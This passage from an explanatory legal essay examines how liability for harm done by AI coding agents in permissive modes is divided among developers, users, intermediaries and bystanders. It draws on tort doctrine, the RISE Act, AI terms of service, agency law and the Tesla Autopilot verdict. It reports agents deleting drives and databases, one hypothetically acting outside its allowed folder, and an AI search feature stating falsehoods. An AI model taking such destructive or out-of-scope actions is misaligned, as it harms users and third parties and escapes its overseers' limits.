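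Some developers sell other businesses access to a model to build into their own agents, and do not control what the final user sees on screen. Such a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials. California excuses raw material suppliers from warning the final user if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changes it, and the supplier has little to do with the finished product. A developer that also designed the finished agent's approval modes could not meet the last condition.

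### Businesses that set an agent's risk level

Suppose the florist's site went down because the hosting company, rather than the web designer, had turned on the no-asking mode for every customer. The developer might argue that warning the hosting company was enough. An Alabama decision quoted in Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* describes the rule for doctors as a "special standard for prescription drugs", which departs from the general duty to warn foreseeable users. The developer would have to persuade a court to extend this exception by showing that the reasons for it also apply to the hosting company.

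The state tests and licenses doctors, but no comparable licence exists for people who configure agents. Skill at a job also does not guarantee skill with a new tool. Witnesses in the da Vinci case said that even surgeons who are experts in open surgery gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures. Similarly, a hosting company can understand servers thoroughly and still be a beginner with agents. A security team that has tested the agent on its own firm's systems has a better claim to be an expert.

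A doctor also judges each patient separately, whereas the hosting company made one decision for thousands of customers. Courts have addressed this difference in mass vaccination cases. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man developed polio after taking an oral vaccine at a public clinic in Montana. The Ninth Circuit held that the maker had to ensure that warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor had weighed the risk for each of them. A platform that sets one mode for everybody resembles the clinic, while an employer that allows the loose mode only for a team working on isolated machines is closer to a prescribing doctor.

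Doctors owe their patients a duty of care and must obtain their informed consent. Employers also owe their staff some duties, but the court in *Webb* left open whether a supplier can rely on a buyer to warn the buyer's employees. The hosting company's duties to the web designer come largely from terms the company wrote, and it may lose customers if its warnings frighten them. The court in *Webb* mentioned this kind of incentive as a reason to doubt that an intermediary will pass on a warning.

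The rule for doctors exists so that patients can make an informed choice about their own treatment. Unlike a patient, the florist had no choice to make. The developer could sensibly use the rule against the web designer if the agent had crashed the designer's own site and the designer complained of not being warned. Against the florist, the developer would instead have to show that it told the hosting company enough to make a careful decision on behalf of people who would never hear about it.

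Even a capable intermediary depends on what the developer discloses. A business advised to use a mode only in isolated environments learns that the mode is dangerous, but not how often or in what way it fails. Anthropic has published some such figures, but updates can make them obsolete. A developer relying on an intermediary would therefore have to keep it informed.

The firm with a security team is therefore the strongest candidate for the learned intermediary rule, as it is under *Scarangella*. The hosting company is a weak candidate, especially if the developer's own software could have displayed a warning to the web designer.

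### The RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would create something like the learned intermediary rule for AI. The bill, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield for AI developers with a transparency mandate.

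The bill defines a learned professional as a licensed individual with specialised training who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment when using AI. To qualify for immunity, the developer must:

- publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, performance, intended uses and limitations, before deployment;
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including those hidden from users;
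- redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and justify each redaction in writing;
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses;
- update all of this within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode.

A developer that misses the 30-day deadline loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation under state law.

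The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would keep their existing duty to verify an AI system's output and stand behind their advice, and denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity". Critics can reply that the immunity covers ordinary carelessness by the developer, so a client whose lawyer or doctor has too little insurance could go uncompensated. The transparency is also optional, because a developer can give up the immunity and keep its documents private. Thirty days is a long time to leave professionals unaware of a serious new fault.

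Bystanders could also lose claims, because the immunity depends on how the professional used the product and the bill does not limit it to claims by clients. If an engineer used an AI tool to design a footbridge and an error in the tool's calculations made the bridge collapse, the developer could argue that the bill barred claims by injured pedestrians, even though they had never hired the engineer.

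However, the bill would do little to protect developers of adjustable coding agents. Most programmers and web designers have no professional licence, and the hosting company is not an individual. The bill also defines an error as an output or action that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a foreseeably harmful way, or as a failure to do what the product claims it can do. An agent that deletes files because its setting allows it to may cause damage without making an error in this sense, and the immunity would then not apply.

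PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Telling users to check for themselves

The RISE Act relies on professionals to check an AI system's output. Google recently tried to make ordinary users responsible for the same checking, but a German court rejected this.

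Google displays AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that some of these summaries falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked sources made the connection. A regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating most of the claims, in a ruling that TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* dates to May 28, 2026.

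Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. Each summary made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges compared the summaries to newspaper teasers, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if people generally regarded it as unreliable. In their view, only Google could check the summaries against the underlying websites.

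Users could not always have checked the summaries using the linked sources anyway. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi, which found that Google's summaries were right 91% of the time with Gemini 3, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers.

The decision is a preliminary injunction about false statements under German law, so it does not bind a court deciding an American product case. Google has pointed out that the decision is not final and still maintains that "people can dig deeper and verify". A prominent warning might also have weakened the court's point that nothing in the summaries suggested they were unreliable. But the publishers were in much the same position as the florist. They were not the people reading the summaries, so a warning would have protected them only if readers had acted on it.

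The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) goes further in *AI and Liability*, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats human employees. On that view, a hosting company that sets the risk level for its customers is directly responsible for what the agent does, whether or not the company passes on the developer's warnings.

Advice to check the output is even less useful when an agent acts without asking. Someone who doubts a search summary can look for another source before relying on the summary. But the florist's shop was already offline by the time the web designer could have checked which address the agent had chosen.

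## How the loss is divided among developer, user and victim

When a court finds both the developer and the user at fault, it must decide how much each pays. Suppose an agent in a permissive mode destroys a bystander's property, worth $1,000,000. A jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer for making the mode too easy to reach, and 70% to the user for turning it on where it could hurt other people. The user can pay only $100,000. State law determines who bears the remaining $600,000, and the answer changes if the user suffered the loss.

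### Dividing damages by fault

Under comparative fault, jurors assign each party a percentage of the blame. Suppose they award a bystander $1 million and assign 30% of the blame to the developer and 70% to the user, who has only $100,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $300,000, the user pays $100,000, and the bystander collects $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the bystander may collect the whole award from either defendant, so the developer pays the $900,000 that the user cannot. The developer can then claim from the user the $600,000 it paid beyond its share, but that claim is largely worthless because the user has no money left.

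| Who suffered the loss | Rule | Developer pays | Injured person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Several liability | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Bystander | Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| User | Pure comparative fault | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| User | No recovery for a claimant mostly at fault | Nothing | Nothing |

The choice between the two rules for bystanders matters only because the user can't pay. If the user had insurance that covered $700,000, the bystander would collect everything and the developer would pay $300,000 under either rule.

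Many states mix the rules. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most claims in 2006. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole award only if the jury assigns it more than half of the blame, so this developer would pay $300,000. Illinois sets the threshold at 25%, so the developer would pay $900,000 there. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as repair bills and lost income, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If the agent had injured the bystander and $400,000 of the award was for pain, the developer would owe at most $720,000 in California, which is all of the $600,000 in economic loss plus 30% of the rest. The florist's $8,000 loss was entirely economic, so a florist in California could collect all of it from the developer if the rule against claims for purely financial loss did not bar the claim.

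In a several-liability state, the developer gains by moving blame to the user, even if nobody has sued the user. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court allowed juries to assign fault to people who aren't parties to the lawsuit. In the example, every percentage point of fault that moves from the developer to the penniless user costs the bystander $10,000. The user's share can be large even when jurors also blame the product. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, they assigned 33% of the fault to the carmaker and 67% to the driver.

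Under the *Restatement (Third)*, jurors consider how risky each person's conduct was, whether the person knew of the risk, and how closely the conduct was connected to the harm. A record of who changed a setting, and after what warning, is directly relevant. Someone who started Claude Code with a command containing the word "dangerously" knew more about the risk than someone who never left the default. The developer's knowledge counts too, and Anthropic's figures on how rarely people refuse a permission prompt would be evidence of what Anthropic knew.

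If the user suffers the $1,000,000 loss and is 70% at fault, the user still recovers $300,000 in a state with pure comparative fault, such as California or New York. In most other states, including Texas and, since 2023, Florida, a claimant who bears more than half of the blame recovers nothing. A Texan user found 50% at fault would receive $500,000, but one found 51% at fault would receive nothing. In some states, a claimant who is exactly 50% at fault also recovers nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still follow an older rule under which almost any carelessness by the claimant defeats a negligence claim.

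Strict liability complicates the comparison because the developer may not have been careless. The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), a suit by the family of a driver who died after his car's door flew open in a crash. General Motors had evidence that he had been drinking and had not worn a seat belt. The court accepted that comparing a person's carelessness with a product's defect is awkward in theory, but trusted juries to do it fairly.

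Under a comment in the earlier *Restatement (Second)*, a user's merely failing to discover a defect is no defence to strict liability, but knowingly using a defective product is. Some courts still draw this distinction. It would help a user who approved one destructive command after dozens of harmless ones, but not one who had seen the agent delete the wrong files the week before and left the mode on anyway.

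### Accepting a risk

Besides alleging carelessness, a developer may argue that the user knowingly accepted the danger, a defense called assumption of risk. The defendant must usually show that the person actually knew of the particular danger, understood it and chose freely to face it. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement* (1929), a young man at Coney Island watched other people fall on the Flopper, a moving belt that made riders tumble, then stepped on and broke his kneecap. New York's highest court overturned his award because falling was the point of the ride.

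Courts have narrowed the defence of assumption of risk. It still defeats a claim outright when the danger is part of the activity, as in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a California case about an injury in a touch football game. If the defendant was at fault and the claimant knowingly went ahead, most states now have jurors weigh the claimant's decision as a form of fault. In Georgia, that decision can still defeat the claim. Tassos M. lost the contents of a drive to Google's Antigravity after turning on Turbo mode. Jurors would probably weigh that choice as fault, and it would not defeat his claim outright, because losing files is not an inherent part of using Turbo mode.

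The requirement of specific knowledge also favours users. Tassos knew that commands would run without his input, but not necessarily that an instruction to clear a cache could erase a drive. A developer could give users that knowledge with a more exact warning, but the warning would also prove that the developer knew its agent made this mistake. A choice made under pressure also may not be free. An employee whose manager insists on the mode that runs commands without asking is in a similar position to the printing worker whose supervisor pressed her to adjust the machine while it ran.

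### Why the user's choice does not bind a bystander

These defences all depend on what the injured person did. Jurors could reduce the florist's award if the florist had noticed strange traffic on Friday and ignored it, but not because the web designer turned off the prompts.

The law sometimes counts one person's fault against another. A company recovers less for its own loss if the loss was partly caused by an employee's carelessness for which the company would be liable. If PocketOS sued Cursor over the deletion of PocketOS's database, jurors could count the fault of any employee who left the powerful key in a readable file against PocketOS, but not against the car rental companies that lost their reservations. Relatives who sue over a death usually recover less if the person who died was partly to blame, which is why the driver's drinking mattered in *Daly*.

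A user's choice of settings can indirectly reduce what an injured bystander recovers. Where liability is several, each defendant owes only its own share of the award, so a reckless choice by a user with no money increases the part the bystander will never collect. Under *Scarangella*, a well-informed choice can also defeat the bystander's strict liability claim against the developer.

### What users and businesses sign

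Developers use contracts to try to settle in advance who bears a loss. Under the section on agents in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give agents, and are "responsible for actions they take". Users must also provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. The terms warn that these actions may not "operate as you intended" and that users should not rely on them without checking them independently.

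A duty to review is hard to reconcile with a mode designed so that people needn't review anything. If the developer sued a user for poor oversight, the user could reply that the developer built and promoted the unsupervised mode. A court might then read "appropriate" oversight as requiring the user to choose a suitable setting and keep a backup, rather than decide on every command.

Both companies also supply their services "as is", which disclaims the promises about quality that the law would otherwise add. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude damages of every kind as far as the law permits and cap any remaining liability at the greater of $100 and the fees the user paid over the previous six months. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the cap at the greater of $100 and 12 months of fees for the service concerned, and exclude damages for lost data. If a court enforced these caps, a subscriber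 who paid $20 a month and lost $1,000,000 could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. Loyal Agents, a project that reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, found that all four put risk on the user without expressly accepting any duty of loyalty in return.

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for claims that other people bring against them. Anthropic's consumer terms require a very broad one from users, covering liabilities and legal fees related to their use of the service or the service's actions. OpenAI's consumer terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

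Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which also govern anyone using an Anthropic API key (a code that lets software call the company's models), require each side to indemnify the other against certain claims. Anthropic covers claims that a customer's authorised, paid use infringed intellectual property. The customer covers claims related to its inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. It is unclear whether the hosting company must cover the florist's claim. The company may have broken no rule, but "inputs" include whatever its users submit, so Anthropic could argue that the claim relates to the web designer's instruction. The hosting company would answer that the harm came from the agent's choice of address. The cap on liability, 12 months of fees for either side, does not apply to these indemnities, so a business that pays little for the service could owe far more than it ever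 paid.

OpenAI indemnifies its API and enterprise customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but not if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filters or safety features. This indemnity would not apply to the florist's case, which has nothing to do with copyright, but it shows that a developer can tie the financial protection it offers to the settings a customer chooses. OpenAI could similarly cover damage caused by agents in a cautious mode and withdraw the cover when a customer loosens the settings.

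A business customer may also be held responsible for its users' choices. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what users do through an application it has built. A hosting company that lets its customers change a setting is therefore responsible to OpenAI for the settings they choose.

### Which terms courts enforce

Courts usually hold people to terms they accepted by clicking a clearly labelled button, even if they never read them. Whether a particular clause is legally effective then depends mainly on who is suing and what they lost.

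| Term | Against a consumer | Against a business | Against a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer of quality | Often works for financial loss; not for physical injury from a defective product | Usually works | No effect |
| Liability cap | Often works for financial loss, unless grossly unfair | Usually works, except for deliberate harm and often gross negligence | No effect |
| Indemnity | Doubtful, especially for the developer's own negligence | Usually works if clearly worded | Does not reduce the claim, but may change who finally pays |

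Physical injury is the clearest limit on shifting losses by contract. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller of new products cannot use disclaimers or waivers to defeat a valid product liability claim for harm to a person. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, treats limits on a consumer's damages for personal injury as presumptively unfair, but not limits on damages for commercial losses. It is often unclear whether the Code covers software. So far, most damage by coding agents has been to files and businesses, where contract terms are strongest.

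California law, which governs OpenAI's consumer terms and most of Anthropic's commercial contracts, further restricts liability waivers and caps. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) concerned a disabled girl who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother signed a release. The state's Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the same court refused to let a business cap its damages for deliberately injuring another business. A developer that kept shipping a mode it knew was wiping customers' drives would risk a finding of gross negligence, and a court might then refuse to enforce its liability cap. Some newer statutes ban certain waivers.

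Courts are reluctant to enforce a promise to pay for someone else's negligence. In Texas, such a promise fails unless the contract expressly covers the other party's own negligence. Anthropic's consumer indemnity covers the user's "use" of the service but does not mention negligence by Anthropic. A judge might also find the indemnity unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce, because it makes a $20 subscriber responsible for a large company's legal bills.

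Because the florist signed nothing, an indemnity matters only after the developer has paid the florist. In the $1,000,000 example, joint and several liability already gives the developer a $600,000 claim against the user. An indemnity could raise that claim to the full $900,000, but the user has no money to pay it. An indemnity from a hosting company with assets and insurance is worth far more, because the developer could then recover even the $300,000 attributed to its own fault.

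The car rental companies in the PocketOS case fall between users and strangers. They presumably had contracts with PocketOS, and any liability cap in those contracts could limit what they recover from PocketOS. The cap would not normally protect Cursor or Railway unless the contract extended its protection to suppliers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do for their own suppliers.

OpenAI also requires consumers to take most disputes to private arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days, and to give up class actions. Anthropic's commercial terms require businesses to arbitrate disputes too. Arbitrators' decisions usually set no precedent. Public rulings on risk settings are therefore more likely to come from lawsuits by bystanders, who never agreed to arbitrate, than from claims by users who lost their own files.

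### The user as the agent's principal

In agency law, the principal is the person an agent represents. Treating an AI agent's user as its principal would make the user liable for whatever the setting authorised, but courts have mostly reached similar results in a simpler way.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's promise of a bereavement refund, even though the chatbot had linked to a page that contradicted the promise. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including chatbots. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another.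 He awarded damages of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied a copy, so the decision leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it. Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The airline ran the chatbot itself, so it had no separate user to blame.

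American law on electronic contracts calls software an "agent" but also treats it as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. According to the drafters' comments, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person to be bound. A user who tells a shopping agent to buy without asking will therefore normally have to pay for what it buys.

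The model law lets an individual cancel a transaction after making an error while dealing with another party's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must act promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This rule suits a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a retailer's website. It fits poorly when the shopper's own agent orders 100 instead of 10, because the shopper made no error in dealing with the retailer's program. That shopper would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

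Singapore's highest court applied the law of mistake to trading software in a dispute between the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine and the trading firm B2C2. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the orders on its platform. With too few orders left, the platform automatically closed the positions of two customers who were trading with borrowed money, at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, whose software defaulted to ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate, when it lacked market data. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

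In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four of the five judges were in the majority. Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 should not profit from the mistake. Because software has no beliefs, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his price, and whether he had meant to exploit that. It found that he had not.

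In *Quoine*, Chief Justice Menon wrote that the traders had been content with whatever their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". They could have bargained for a right to review each trade first, but did not. Someone who turns off an agent's approval prompts has made a similar choice, and a court following *Quoine* would be reluctant to let them reconsider a deal after it went wrong. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have undone the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

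The majority's reasoning is harder to apply to current AI agents. B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that the behaviour of an agent built on a language model can vary when a prompt is repeated. Such an agent's programmer also works for the developer, not the user. A court would probably have to examine what the user knew when choosing the setting and writing the instruction, which is closer to how the law judges someone who hires help.

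Gabison and Xian develop that comparison for harm to third parties. A principal can be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it, and may also be liable for the agent's wrongs even when the principal did nothing wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites similar rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which covers careless selection, training and supervision as well as acts within the agent's authority. The web designer's decision to let the agent send heavy traffic unwatched is naturally described as careless supervision.

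Other parts of agency law don't fit AI systems. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree, which software cannot do. A principal's automatic liability usually requires a wrong by the agent, so a court would first have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, considers the comparison "actively unhelpful" for highly autonomous systems because it presumes that the system itself bears responsibility.

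Matthew Oliver raises a more practical objection, which Kolt also discusses. Under agency law, a person who controls how the work is done is more likely to be liable than one who leaves the details to an independent contractor. If courts applied that rule mechanically, it would reward users for loosening their settings. A web designer who approved every command would resemble an employer, and so would be more likely to be liable than one who approved nothing. The rules on careless selection and supervision reduce this problem, because under them giving up control can itself be negligent. A court could also avoid it by treating the agent as a tool, as Rivers did with the chatbot.

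Kolt would use agency law as a guide and allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Relevant facts include who had the safety test results and who could change the agent's design. These facts would often point to the developer, though the user may be the only one who knows that a project folder contains an old address. Considering resources is controversial because having money is not a form of fault. Joint and several liability already has a similar effect when a wealthy developer pays a poor user's share of the damages.

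Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users should divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have made clear who is initially liable. They reason that developers cannot anticipate every use of their agents and may not want to bear risks they can't measure. This is sensible for losses that fall on the people who sign the contract. But if developers and users can both avoid paying for harm to third parties, neither has much reason to negotiate about preventing it.

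### Managed investment accounts

People have long paid professionals to take risks for them within limits they chose. In a discretionary investment account, the client agrees to a risk profile and the adviser trades without asking about each purchase. If the adviser keeps to the profile and the market falls, the client usually bears the loss, because the adviser promises care and loyalty but does not guarantee a profit.

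Under *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978), a federal case from Michigan, a broker who controls a client's account must manage it in line with the client's needs and objectives, keep up with the market, report every completed trade and explain the risks plainly. A broker who only carries out a client's orders has much narrower duties, which mostly end when each trade is complete. The broker's duties therefore increase as the client has less to approve, which is the reverse of what AI developers' terms provide. OpenAI's agreement with businesses, as quoted in Loyal Agents, describes the two sides as "independent contractors" and denies that they are agents.

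An investment adviser may have to pay for a client's losses if the client's risk profile was unsuitable from the start. American rules require brokers to consider a retail client's age, finances, experience and tolerance for risk before recommending an investment. If a pensioner ticks "aggressive" on a form but needs the money for next year's rent, the form does not by itself settle whether a risky investment is suitable. AI developers rarely ask users for comparable information. An agent may offer the same settings to a security engineer with a disposable test machine and a photographer with the only copies of ten years' work. A court that applied the suitability requirement to AI agents would look most closely at default settings, because a user who never opened the settings menu has not described any tolerance for risk.

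An adviser can also be liable for departing from the client's chosen risk profile. In the late 1990s Mercury Asset Management ran part of Unilever's British pension fund, aiming to beat a benchmark by 1% a year and fall no more than 3% below it. The portfolio fell more than 10% below the benchmark. Unilever sued for negligence, and Mercury replied that the 3% figure was not a guarantee. Merrill Lynch, which had bought Mercury, settled during the trial in 2001, reportedly for about £70 million, so no judge decided whether exceeding the 3% limit was enough to prove carelessness. A developer whose agent got around a user's restriction on deleting files would have a weaker excuse, because a program can enforce that restriction but nobody can enforce a limit on market losses.

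The usual measure of damages for unsuitable investment advice could also be used to divide losses caused by AI agents. If an adviser put a cautious client into an aggressive portfolio that lost $44,000, and a portfolio suited to the client's chosen risk profile would have lost $14,000 over the same period, the client can claim about $30,000 and bears the rest. Suppose a user's setting let an agent edit files in one folder, and the agent damaged $2,000 of work there before going outside the folder and destroying $10,000 of work elsewhere. Under the same measure, the user would bear the $2,000, unless the agent was defective in some other way, and the developer would pay the $10,000.

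An investor can look up how much a cautious or aggressive portfolio lost in past bad years. Few users of AI agents could find a comparable figure for the risk setting they select, so their choice is weaker evidence that they accepted the size of the loss.

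## Driver assistance: settings, overrides and the Tesla cases

Courts have barely begun to divide losses between AI developers and people who loosen an agent's settings, but they have started to divide them between carmakers and drivers who use driver assistance. This software steers and brakes while a human supervises. The driver decides when to turn it on and, in newer cars, how assertively it drives. The best-known American cases involve Tesla.

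### Why the human is still the driver

The Society of Automotive Engineers, an industry body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which can control steering and speed together but needs a person to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The law treats that person as the driver. If the car runs a stop sign, the driver has broken traffic law, and anyone injured can sue the driver for negligence as if the software had been off. Some statutes make the system or its company the driver of a more automated car, but they don't cover Level 2.

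The injured person can also sue the carmaker over a defect in the car, because an accident can have more than one legal cause. Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial cause of the injury but need not be the main one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The injured person can therefore accept that the driver was careless and still argue that the car's design made that carelessness more likely.

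### The crash on Card Sound Road

That was the argument in *Benavides v. Tesla*. George McGee bought a 2019 Model S with Autopilot to help with the 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On April 25, 2019, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot was on and had limited the car to 45 mph because the road was not a highway. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

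The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, crossed a T-intersection and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, including its braking, while the car continued to steer. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also disabled the separate emergency braking system. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound a collision warning or brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact.

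The court's order and Tesla's post-trial motion also describe the warnings differently. According to the order, 66 seconds before the crash the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake, and McGee received no other alert until Autopilot shut off. In its motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The two accounts can both be true if most of the warnings came in the first nine of those seconds, but then they did little to bring McGee's eyes back to the road just before the crash.

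### What the plaintiffs blamed on Tesla

The plaintiffs first argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for. The owner's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee turn it on anyway. The plaintiffs proposed geofencing, which uses a car's location to restrict where a feature works. Cadillac's Super Cruise system already did this, and in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

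Tesla replied that industry guidance left it to the driver to decide when and where to use Level 2 features. It said that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and that only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing. That Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which Autopilot did not. Tesla also said its system followed lane markings instead of relying on maps. This is hard to reconcile with the 45 mph limit, because if the software could distinguish a highway from a rural road well enough to cap the speed, Tesla could presumably have programmed it not to steer on rural roads.

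The plaintiffs also said that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. Autopilot checked for hands on the wheel and locked drivers out for the rest of the trip if they ignored repeated warnings. McGee was locked out 23 times in three months. He often got around the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already triggered one lockout and was one warning chime away from another. The plaintiffs' expert Alan Moore proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three lockouts. Tesla had recorded McGee's behaviour without significantly restricting his use of the system, so it could hardly claim that his inattention was unexpected.

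The third complaint concerned marketing and warnings. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Parts of the commercial were staged, and one car crashed during filming. Tesla's own surveys showed that many consumers thought "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. He knew he was responsible for the car, but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

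In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom let the design and warning claims go to trial but dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). Tesla had argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that jurors could reasonably find that danger less obvious.

Bloom also found that the messages on the car's screen were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers to hold the wheel without mentioning that someone could die if they didn't. A developer that merely labels an agent's loosest mode "not recommended" could have the same problem in Florida. She noted that Florida courts often hear failure-to-warn claims from people who never used the product. The florist could rely on cases like the one in which a woman sued a paint manufacturer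 for failing to warn the painters at her workplace about fumes.

Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and one of them, Mary Cummings, knew of no specific study showing that Tesla drivers reach for their phones more often than other drivers. Tesla's expert staged crash tests at night, with a Tahoe parked sideways behind road signs and the test cars approaching at about McGee's speed. Tesla said that none of the top-rated cars of 2019 could have avoided the collision. The plaintiffs objected that the tests were run with driver assistance off, but Bloom admitted the night tests into evidence and left the dispute to the jury. The tests were most relevant to the claim that the car should have braked, and did not show whether a better design would have kept McGee's eyes on the road.

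### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of that, about $43 million, and not McGee's share of about $86 million. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim, bringing its total to about $243 million.

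*Benavides* shows that jurors can put most of the blame on the person who chose to use the system and still hold the maker liable to a bystander. It doesn't establish that a carmaker must geofence its software, because the jurors heard several theories of what was wrong with the car and the verdict doesn't show which they accepted.

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In August 2025 it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that the jury had been influenced by irrelevant evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Bloom refused, writing in a decision published in February 2026 that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026).

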